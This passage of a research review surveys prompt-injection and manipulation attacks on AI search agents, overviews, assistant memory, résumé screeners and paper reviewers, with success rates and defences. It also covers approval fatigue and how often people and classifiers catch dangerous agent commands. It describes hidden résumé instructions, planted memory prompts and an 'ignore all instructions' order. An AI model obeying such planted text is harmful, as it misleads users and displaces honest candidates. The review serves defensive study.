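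Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of pages that seemed to agree. The attack succeeded 39 per cent of the time with one page, 55 per cent with two and 77 per cent with three. Adding copies of the same page or changing its position in the results made little difference. The agent apparently treated different-looking pages as independent sources, even though one attacker could have written them all.

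Some attacks changed the answer without winning a recommendation. The researchers scored how far each answer moved from the reference answer towards the attacker's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among the citation chains that failed to win an endorsement, 15 per cent still moved the answer by at least 0.3 compared with the clean run. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers moved that far in 8 of 264 attacked cases. Ordinary variation may explain some of these shifts, because the comparison used only one clean run for each question.

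Chen and colleagues then tried two defences on three of the weaker models. The first was a prompt that told the agent to examine its sources, look for independent confirmation and treat web content as potentially hostile. The second was the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, slightly changed to make the test comparable. The table shows the attack success rate in each case.

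| Model | No defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning prompt helped all three models overall, but it didn't protect Gemini 3 Flash against citation chains, which succeeded in 68.2 per cent of cases with the prompt and 65.9 per cent without it. The OpenClaw setup helped two models and made the third slightly worse. With this setup, the success rate of attacks using a single fake authority against Gemini 3 Flash rose from 27.3 to 59.1 per cent. The study doesn't identify which part of the setup caused this. A company therefore can't assume that a defence tested with one model will work with another.

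Asking the agent to check its own answer is unlikely to be enough. When attacks succeeded on the consumer technology questions, models rated the credibility of their own answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. A separate model with no information about the attacks rated the same answers at 0.30.

A model that resists fake evidence can also reject real evidence. In ten further scenarios, a user asked about installing add-ons for OpenClaw. In eight of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 denied that OpenClaw or a suitable add-on was legitimate, even though the search results were clean. GPT-5.4-mini answered sensibly with clean results, but recommended an invented add-on all ten times when the results included fake pages.

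These percentages apply to cases where an attacker's pages have already reached the search results. Chen and colleagues assumed that step would succeed, so a company can't tell from the figures how often its staff will receive a manipulated answer.

### Manipulated search overviews

Many search engines now show an AI-written overview that cites a few of the results below it. In *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, Smirnov (2026) studied whether a site could get cited in the overview by changing only its snippet, the short description under its link.

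Smirnov first looked for stable preferences. A simplified overview system chose the three most relevant results for each of 90 shopping searches, and Smirnov repeated every search seven times with changes such as a different order, prompt or model. In 48 of the 90 searches, at least one result was cited all seven times. Some of those results may have been cited because they were better, although Smirnov argues that most of the results were relevant.

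Smirnov then trained a small language model to rewrite snippets, rewarding it when the overview cited the new version. The training failed when the model was given only the snippet it was rewriting, but worked when it was also given the competing snippets, which suggests that an overview favours the snippets that look best in comparison with the others. In one search for gift cards, the overview did not cite a shop's original snippet in any of seven attempts, but it cited both of the rewritten versions that Smirnov shows.

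The method worked against three of OpenAI's smaller models but failed against a fourth, GPT-5 mini, which relied more on the web address than on the snippet. Smirnov also tried three ways of getting irrelevant or harmful content into the overview's sources, two of which failed. In the third, Smirnov put a dangerous suggestion into a competing snippet, the rewriter copied it, and the overview system cited the result.

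The experiment shows that a citation may lead to a page whose owner has tuned its text to win citations, but not how well the technique would work on a commercial search engine. In most of the tests, the overview system named its three chosen sources without writing a summary, so the study measures which sources got cited, not what a user would have read.

### Preferences planted in memory

Text planted in an assistant's memory can also affect later answers on other subjects. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to use this for advertising.

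Its researchers spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found over 50 promotional prompts (the body of the report says 50) from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. The prompts sat behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links on ordinary websites. When a user clicked one, the user's assistant opened with an instruction already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source or a leading provider. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy.

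All the companies were real businesses, and free tools for making such buttons were already available. One of the companies sold security products.

Microsoft observed attempts, but it doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the preference or whether any recommendation changed as a result. Its examples of harm, a finance chief who signs a bad contract and a small business that loses its reserves, are hypothetical. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The OECD's entry nevertheless treats the harm as having already happened, on the grounds that the attempts were real.

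In Cahyono's experiment, five inexpensive models each summarized a news article containing one planted line addressed to AI assistants, then wrote notes about the user for later. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro always recorded that the user wanted brief answers, and usually added that the user wanted no warnings, although the user had expressed neither preference.

The models then answered questions about 100 everyday decisions with those notes in memory. Gemini's answers lacked at least one critical point 93 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent after the same article without the planted line. For DeepSeek, the figures were 84 and 7 per cent. Almost none of the incomplete answers included a warning that something was missing. Where the right choice depended on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, the two models usually picked an option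 without explaining the trade-off. A forwarded email had about the same effect as the article, so an assistant that reads suppliers' emails and keeps notes could have the same problem.

The attack doesn't work on every model. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave essentially the same answers with and without the planted line. GLM-5.3 Flash fell in between, missing a critical point in 34 per cent of answers with the line and 11 per cent without it.

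Cahyono did not show that the omissions harmed anyone. The test used GPT-6 Luna, not human readers, to play the user and make a plan from each answer. Planted preferences did not increase the share of harmful or uninformed plans, perhaps because the model already had the information the answers left out.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

The most familiar remedy is to cite sources. If each sentence of a supplier summary links to the passage behind it, a buyer can catch a false price in seconds. But the link shows only where a statement came from. In the supplier example, the source is the attacker's own email, and in Smirnov's experiment, the manipulation produced the citation. Several citations can even make a false claim more convincing if one person wrote all the cited pages. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether sources are independent and whether chains of citations hold up,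 but they did not test a system that does this.

Citations are even less useful for catching omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. They also help only if readers follow them. Smirnov cites a report that some publishers lost 58 per cent of their clicks to AI overviews, which suggests that many people read no further than the overview.

Processing documents separately, as in the map-reduce pattern, keeps one supplier's email from changing the summary of another's, though an email can still distort its own summary. Separation also gives little protection against fake pages that agree with each other, because each page can pass through its own model unchanged and the agreement appears only when the system combines the results. Some useful comparisons, such as noticing that a new quote contradicts last month's, require reading documents together.

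Separation can also apply to memory. Cahyono had models list the points a user needed to know before they saw the stored notes about the user, then write a short answer that included those points. The test used stored preferences and a user who asked for simplicity, with no planted line. The share of Gemini's answers that lacked a critical point fell from 68 to 44 per cent, and DeepSeek's from 47 to 19 per cent. The method needs one extra call to the model per answer. It protects the list from a corrupted memory but wouldn't protect it from a hostile email that the model has to read to write the list.

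Marking missing content works best when the system can identify what it removed. Fox and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models detected deletions more easily when a placeholder replaced the missing text. A filter could leave such a placeholder, and a gate could report that it had left an attachment unopened. The assistant could then tell the buyer that the summary is incomplete. The buyer would still have to open the original to find out what was missing. Placeholders also can't mark content that the model itself left out, because no filter or gate removed it.

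Telling a model to disclose its omissions helps only partly. When Cahyono added an instruction to keep critical information and disclose any cuts, 2 to 8 per cent of answers still had an undisclosed gap, compared with 54 per cent for Gemini without it. However, 58 per cent of Gemini's answers still lacked a critical point, down from 68 per cent, so the instruction more often told users about a gap than filled it.

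Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, to find gaps that nobody had marked. This caught 24.6 per cent of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of complete notes. A single prompt that combined the steps caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. On real notes from three commercial products, the list-based method caught 51.7 per cent of the notes with known omissions but flagged 22.4 per cent of those in which earlier reviewers had found no errors, though some of those flags may have been correct.

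A purchasing department could apply the same idea with its own list of required details. Every summary would have to state the price, quantity, delivery date and any change to bank details, or say that the email doesn't mention them. A hostile email could still make the assistant falsely write "no change" beside the price, but a buyer could check that statement against the email, and software could check it against the order. The summary could still omit an important point that isn't on the list.

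## Biased scores, rankings and routine decisions

A priority or score is harder to check than a summary. A buyer who doubts a summary can compare it with the original email, but the effect of a priority or score depends on how everything else scored. A "medium" rating may look reasonable when the buyer reads that email alone, yet be wrong when compared with the 30 emails ahead of it in the queue. The supplier-email assistant, résumé screeners and shopping assistants all sort items this way.

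### What isolation protects

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyse a product recommender that reads customer reviews from an online shop and lists the good and bad points of each product. If a single model reads all the reviews together, one hostile review can contain instructions to recommend a particular product or criticise a competitor. If the model has to cite a review for each point, customers can check the praise, but they still can't see why the model passed over other products.

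The map-reduce pattern is more secure. A separate model reads each review and sorts it into fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". An attacker can still write a review that credits a product with every good quality, but that review is only one among many and can't affect how the system reads reviews of other products.

A résumé screener lacks that last protection, because each candidate's score depends entirely on the one résumé they send. A hidden line might tell the model that this candidate is the best, or to ignore anyone who worked for a certain company. If a separate model processes each résumé, the second instruction does nothing because that model receives no other résumés, but the first can still work. Ranking résumés by their similarity to the job requirements, without a model reading them, is also vulnerable because candidates can tailor their text to the public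 advertisement. If a model then summarizes the top candidates together, injected text in any of their résumés can affect the whole summary.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could also gain a higher rank by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. An interviewer can question the claims in an inflated résumé, but a hidden instruction can make the score false even when the visible résumé is entirely honest.

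Isolation also stops one entry from changing another's score, but it doesn't protect the other's place in the ranking. If an employer can interview only 50 people, each candidate who gets in unfairly pushes someone else out, even though nobody else's score has changed. Similarly, a supplier can't lower a rival's priority in the email queue if the assistant reads each email separately, but a false "urgent" label on the supplier's own email still makes the rival wait longer.

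### Manipulated résumés

Akdemir and Levy, who work for the job site Indeed, found that some job seekers already hide instructions to AI in their résumés. The hidden text they found was always very small and white. In one case, the candidate asked any AI reading the résumé to mark them as extremely qualified and pass them to the next step. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (2025), Akdemir and Levy tested how well such instructions work. Their system compares a résumé with each of an employer's criteria and gives a label from 0 (no evidence) to 4.

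The researchers prepared ten injections and, in each experiment, put three copies of one into every résumé. They tried each injection on five OpenAI models, with 12 ways of arranging the prompt and two output formats, for a total of 1,200 experiments. Every experiment used the same 50 pairs of candidates and jobs, with 485 criteria in total. An attack succeeded if it reduced the share of 0 labels by a statistically significant amount. The success rate measures the share of experiments with a detectable effect, not how many candidates would have reached an interview.

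| Model | Experiments in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9.6% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 48.7% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52.1% |

The wording of the injection also affected how often it succeeded. A claim that the chief executive had personally vetted the candidate succeeded in 46.7 per cent of experiments, compared with 16.7 per cent for a plain order to ignore all instructions and 8.3 per cent for a plea about a children's charity.

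The best defence put the résumé inside tags marking it as untrusted and added a warning, just before and after it, that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. This reduced the attack success rate to 4 per cent, and only gpt-4.1-nano remained vulnerable, to two of the ten injections. Some arrangements without a warning had a success rate of 54 per cent. The warning would be false for most candidates, but the only drawback Akdemir and Levy noticed was that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer. They left testing whether the defences make the labels less accurate overall to later work. A success rate of zero also doesn't prove that an attack had no influence, because with 485 criteria per experiment, a fall of three or four percentage points would have been too small to count as a success.

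Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four newer models with instructions hidden at the top, middle or end of a résumé. They report that separating the résumé from the system's instructions reduced compliance with the hidden instructions from about 96 per cent to below 6 per cent, but the defences worked better on some models than on others. GPT-OSS-120B followed none of the hidden instructions once the prompt warned it about them. Nemotron-3-Ultra still followed them when the prompt contained a warning and the software replaced the spaces in the résumé with a marker.

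Roy and colleagues also checked whether the models' stated reasons still matched the evidence. In 2,191 comparisons, which included attacks by company users as well as by candidates, the attack reversed the decision 93 times, and every reversal came with a new inconsistency in the justification. When the decision stayed the same, a new inconsistency appeared in only 8 of 2,098 cases. An inconsistent justification is therefore a useful sign of a successful attack, but a reviewer may need the résumé to spot it. In one example, the model changed its assessment of the requirements from "not met" to "met" and changed its explanation to match. A test that checks only decisions would record the eight cases with unchanged decisions as harmless, although the candidate's file now contains a false assessment.

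### Choices between close options

An attack has more effect when the options are nearly equal. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a benchmark built around this idea. A model had to choose the best of about five options in paper review, online shopping or recruitment, with 200 cases in each field. In recruitment, for example, the best candidate met all three criteria (education, experience and skills), and the others met two. The researchers added text to one of the weaker options and measured how often the model still chose the best one.

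The table shows the share of correct choices before and after the added text ordered the model to choose the weaker option.

| Model | Paper review | Shopping | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% → 82.0% | 86.5% → 40.5% | 64.5% → 25.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% → 79.0% | 92.5% → 97.0% | 67.5% → 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 88.0% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 82.0% → 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0% → 89.0% | 89.5% → 88.0% | 80.0% → 55.0% |

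Gemini 3 Pro resisted these orders in shopping and recruitment, and DeepSeek-R1 resisted them in paper review and shopping. No model resisted them in all three fields. Models that resisted the orders could still be misled by false prestige. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in recruitment fell from 83.5 to 41.5 per cent when a weaker candidate had an invented recommendation from an authority, such as a chief executive. In shopping, all four models lost between 18.5 and 24.5 percentage points when a weaker product came with a claim of thousands of sales.

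The individual figures are less certain than they look. Without any added text, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in recruitment ranged from 56.5 to 91 per cent across the benchmark's tests, so its apparent improvement under attack may partly reflect a low starting score.

The quality gap between candidates has a clearer effect. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4o in recruitment with weaker candidates who missed one or two criteria. When they missed one, an injected instruction reduced accuracy from 85 to 61.5 per cent. When they missed two, accuracy stayed at 99 per cent. A company that tests its screener only with obviously unqualified candidates could therefore conclude that it is safe and miss the risk among similar candidates near the cut-off.

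A warning in the prompt eliminated the 20.5-point loss caused by orders in recruitment for GPT-4o, but only reduced the loss caused by false sales claims in shopping from 19.5 to 8.5 points.

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, found that two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were similarly vulnerable to false claims. They asked for ranked lists of restaurants, hotels and tours, then edited one of the web pages the model read so that it promoted a chosen business. An automated attacker had up to 20 attempts in each trial and could see the business's rank after each one. The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, although fewer than one trial in ten succeeded on the first attempt. Reusing the successful edits in new sessions put the business first 80.5 per cent of the time.

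In the trials that covered every technique, visible claims such as a ready-made ranking reached first place 10 times out of 12, while visible commands to the model did so twice out of 12. A filter that looks only for commands would miss these claims, which succeeded more often. The results are limited in the same way as Chen and colleagues' study of search agents, because the edited page was already among the pages the model read.

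### Separating an attack from the model's own bias

Models can favour some options even without an attacker, so measuring an attack's effect requires running the same model on the same material with and without the attack. Caville and colleagues replayed the unedited pages 160 times, and the chosen business never came first. The 62 successes are therefore very unlikely to have been ordinary variation.

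Peer review shows how misleading an attack's success rate can be without such a comparison. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested ten models as reviewers of 1,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The prompt stated that the conference accepts less than a quarter of submissions. Each model reviewed the papers with no injection, with an injected line calling the paper really good and asking for high scores, and with one calling it really bad and asking for low scores. The table gives the share of papers that six of the models rated as borderline accept or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43 per cent of the time.

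| Model | Injected criticism | No injection | Injected praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 54% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 5% | 6% | 5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every paper when praise was injected, but the attack raised its acceptance rate by only 6 percentage points. Without the attack, the rate was already 51 points above that of human reviewers. For GPT-5 mini, the attack added 46 points to a rate that was already 11 points above the human one. Human ratings are not a perfect standard, so the gaps between the models and the human reviewers show how far the models depart from human practice, not how often they are wrong. Injected criticism is a better measure of the attacker's control over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because its ratings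 had much more room to fall than to rise.

Three models, including the last two in the table, hardly reacted to the injections. But 56 to 70 per cent of their ratings were numbers not on the conference's scale, such as 4. Keuper suggests that models which follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. If so, some models appear resistant only because they follow instructions poorly, including legitimate ones.

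Keuper also found that tools that extracted the text of a PDF passed on white or tiny words to the model, while a tool that read the page as an image did not. An employer could read pages as images to remove instructions that no human reader would see, but this would leave visible ones in place.

Other biases concern who the candidate is or how they write. Roy and colleagues made 80 versions of each résumé that differed only in the name. They found no statistically significant difference in scores between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Individual scores could still differ sharply, as when GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In a parallel test with names common in the United States, only Nemotron-3-Ultra showed significant differences between groups.

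*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) examines whether a model prefers résumés it wrote. The researchers paired human-written résumés with AI-written versions describing the same candidate. Because a model might prefer its own version for being clearer, they also had people compare the quality of the writing without knowing who wrote it. Defences against injection would not remove such a preference or any bias about names, so an employer has to measure and correct these separately.

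### Whether people correct a biased recommendation

The usual remedy for a biased score is to have a person make the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. Each participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly qualified, two of them white and two from another racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified.

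Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, the estimated chance that a participant would choose mostly white candidates was 49 per cent without advice. It rose to 90 per cent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's rate of preference. The advice influenced even some participants who rated it as poor.

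Since the four main candidates were about equally good, following the AI was not an obvious mistake in any single case. The bias became visible only across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees one shortlist can't detect it. The AI never recommended the fifth candidate, so the experiment doesn't show that people would accept a clearly unqualified candidate on an AI's recommendation.

The participants were not professional recruiters, which may have affected the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, used online workers with no stake in the task. Among studies in which experts did tasks similar to their own work, three found much weaker evidence of automation bias and four found none.

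But professionals can fail to correct a biased system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission group that published the results, the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it. Experts may rely on AI less than online workers do and still be unable to tell which advice is biased.

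Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who searched a database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI produced alone, and that more deliberation led to fairer results. However, those recruiters weren't correcting an AI's shortlist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with AI suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

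Human review is therefore likely to help most when the reviewer has enough time and forms an opinion before seeing the score. A reviewer who sees only the 50 people on a shortlist can remove a bad candidate but can't restore a good one who was left out. (Fatigue among staff who approve an agent's actions is a further problem.)

### How small effects add up

Suppose an employer receives 500 applications for 50 interview places. Ten candidates hide an instruction in their résumés, and five of them get a place they would not otherwise have had. Those five take 10 per cent of the places, although the ten who hid instructions make up only 2 per cent of the applicants. If the other scores are unchanged, the five honest candidates who would have taken the last places are rejected.

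The screener has now made ten wrong decisions, five in each direction, and 490 correct ones, so its accuracy is 98 per cent. That figure is high mainly because most applicants were never close to the cut-off.

The share of displaced places is

(manipulated résumés × share that wrongly get in) ÷ interview places

or 10 × 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.1. The total number of applicants doesn't appear in the formula. If a defence reduced the share that wrongly get in to one in ten, the manipulators would take one place, or 2 per cent. But if the trick spread online and 40 candidates used it with the original success rate, they would take 20 places, or 40 per cent. A tester should count only candidates who would have missed the shortlist with a clean résumé, because one who would have got in anyway displaces nobody.

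In the supplier-email example, suppose staff deal with 100 high-priority emails each morning. If five suppliers a day falsely raise the priority of a routine message, five other emails are not dealt with that morning. Over 250 working days, 1,250 emails are delayed. Each delay might last only a few hours, and staff would have little reason to investigate any one of them.

### Whose loss counts as minor

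The attack in the example may do the employer little harm beyond five wasted interviews. The displaced candidates were near the bottom of the shortlist, so the employer may well hire the same person it would have hired without the attack. Each displaced candidate has lost the whole opportunity and will probably never find out why, but a manager who counts only the employer's losses could reasonably call the effect minor.

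Experiments can also leave out some of the people affected. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants shopped for books, a fifth of which the researchers had secretly designated as sponsored. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarizes the two experiments and their 2,012 participants, says that active persuasion by a chatbot led people to choose sponsored books much more often than ordinary search placement did. Their willingness to keep the book instead of taking a dollar did not fall significantly. By that measure, the buyers may have lost little, but it doesn't cover the sellers of the other books, who would have lost sales in a real shop.

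The buyers were also poor at noticing the persuasion. When asked which products the chatbot had promoted, their accuracy was 17.9 per cent, or 9.5 per cent when the chatbot was told to conceal its aim. Random guessing would have scored about 20 per cent, although the comparison is rough because people who noticed nothing scored zero. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that nobody has lost anything.

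Akdemir and Levy note that a job seeker who appears to be an attacker might have used a third-party tool that added the hidden text without permission. They prefer to make the injection ineffective and still assess the candidate. Automatic rejection would protect the other applicants' places, but it could punish someone who did nothing wrong.

Before calling an effect minor, assessors should name the people it affects and record whether they can discover and reverse it. A delayed supplier can send a reminder the next day, but a rejected applicant can't appeal against a hidden line in someone else's résumé. The employer therefore has to look for the error, for instance by removing hidden text from all the résumés near the cut-off and scoring them again. Legal duties may also apply, particularly in hiring.

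## Operator time and false blocks

Searching résumés for hidden text takes staff time, and so do the controls that prevent worse harms. When the supplier-email gate holds up a suspicious payment, someone has to read the request, decide whether to approve it and perhaps call the supplier. The gate also holds up some legitimate payments, which take just as long to review. A control therefore reduces security risk but adds work, which the company pays for every day, even when nobody attacks it.

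### How a control creates work

Approvals are the most visible part of this work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 production agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 prompt a person to approve individual actions as they come up. One request to a coding agent, such as reorganising a program's login code, can set off dozens of prompts, each interrupting the developer's other work.

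A false block takes more than a click to resolve because it leaves the task unfinished. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's agent usually recovers with one retry. But if an unattended agent is blocked repeatedly, there is no one for it to ask, so the system ends the run. A person later has to find out why and start the task again.

Small error rates matter in long tasks. At the classifier's false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, and if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false block in a run of n calls would be

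1 − 0.996ⁿ

or 33 per cent for 100 calls and 87 per cent for 500. Real errors probably cluster, because an agent often repeats the same kind of command within a task. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10 per cent of sessions include a refusal. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from false ones.

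Staff also have to investigate refusals. If the gate refuses a payment to an unregistered account, the request may have come from a fraudster or from a supplier who has changed banks. To find out, they have to open the original email, compare it with the order and contact the supplier on a known number. A correct refusal can take longer to investigate than a false one, because the company will also want to know what else the attacker sent.

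### Measuring false blocks

A test of false blocks needs harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones. Otherwise, a control can score well by refusing anything that looks unusual. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 102 dangerous tasks in which a coding agent has to run a project tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block of a twin is a false block.

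Controls that check only the text of a request and a command can't distinguish a dangerous command from its safe twin, and in the tests they blocked both. Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what it changes, and gives a short report to a second model. Caper keeps the changes if that model approves them; otherwise it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Caper blocked 1.0 per cent of the safe twins, and 7.8 per cent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3 per cent or more for the six existing systems. Giving the second model a prediction of a command's effects also reduced harm, but only observed effects reduced false blocks as well.

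The researchers designed both the system and this benchmark, and ran each task once. Trial runs also work only for effects that software can undo, so Caper disconnects its sandbox from the network. The supplier-email gate cannot test a payment by sending it and then reversing it. It has to assess payments before they happen, so it will make more mistakes than a control that can check the result.

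### Approval fatigue

People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate because the figure is self-reported. One interviewee said that constant approvals defeat the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

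Attention falls more for some requests than for others. In the survey, 76.6 per cent said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent said they do so when a request is unexpected. Sending people fewer requests, mostly of these kinds, should lead to more careful decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. A system that learned from these approvals might stop asking about an action only because its users had stopped reading the requests.

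Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect agents with the "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice at handling a machine's failures as the machine does more of the work. A buyer who only approves payments may eventually forget what a normal order from each supplier looks like. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that preserves their expertise. Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

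### How many dangerous commands people catch

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison of human reviewers and its automated check. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

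The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), and the automated check caught 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught the dangerous command about 17 per cent of the time when it came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout the session.

A second control adds little if it mostly catches what the first one already stops. The automated check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only 6 of them. The check and the testers together would have caught 89.6 per cent, barely more than the check alone.

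These figures warrant caution, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The setting was also artificial, since the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no projects of their own to protect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click. The commands were also clearly dangerous. The classifier missed a larger share of the real cases described earlier, which depended more on what the user had meant.

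Anthropic's data from ordinary use support the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. The check may not explain the whole difference, because a model graded the harm and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

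Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of single permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject 39 per cent of them. A plan describes the work in terms the user understands, and the user may object to it for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, people evidently exercise judgement when they consider a whole course of action. Asking users to approve plans could make better use of their attention, provided that another control checks whether the agent keeps to the plan.

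### What the approval request shows

Part of the problem is that an approval prompt may show only the current request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

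Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to make 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact values in the tool call. The third, a plain log, also included the user's original instructions and a chronological list of the agent's actions. The fourth gave the same facts as the log but connected them to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

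| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Plain log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Compared with the short description, the consequence screen more than halved unsafe approvals but doubled the time participants took. Participants rated the work much more demanding and refused slightly more of the legitimate requests.

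Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and it is uncertain whether also stating the consequence helps. Hossain and colleagues estimated that, after adjustment, stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The study had only 20 people per screen, too few to settle the question. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen.

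The statement also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues separately tested the monitoring software behind it on 120 violations. It identified 107, missed seven and could not decide on six. A reviewer who trusts the statement may approve a violation that the software missed. The study did not test whether people notice wrong statements.

The results would probably be worse in real work. With the short description, these volunteers refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6 per cent. The tasks differed in many ways, but the volunteers had good reason to keep looking because half of their decisions involved an unsafe request, while a purchasing clerk might see one in several months.

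### Rules that users write in advance

If repeated questions wear people out, they could answer once and let software apply the answer. Yan (2026) tested this idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who do not work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day, which had 18 actions and no attacker. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or posting publicly that the user was away.

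One group approved every action individually. Another used a model that let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but writing the rules took time. People who used rules spent an average of 128.8 seconds in total, against 142.1 for people who approved everything individually, and the difference was too uncertain to count as a saving. The rules might save time over weeks of use, since people write them only once.

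People with rules blocked fewer of the unwanted actions, about 40 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for those who approved each action and 54 per cent for those with the automated review. Only the difference between rules and individual approval remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

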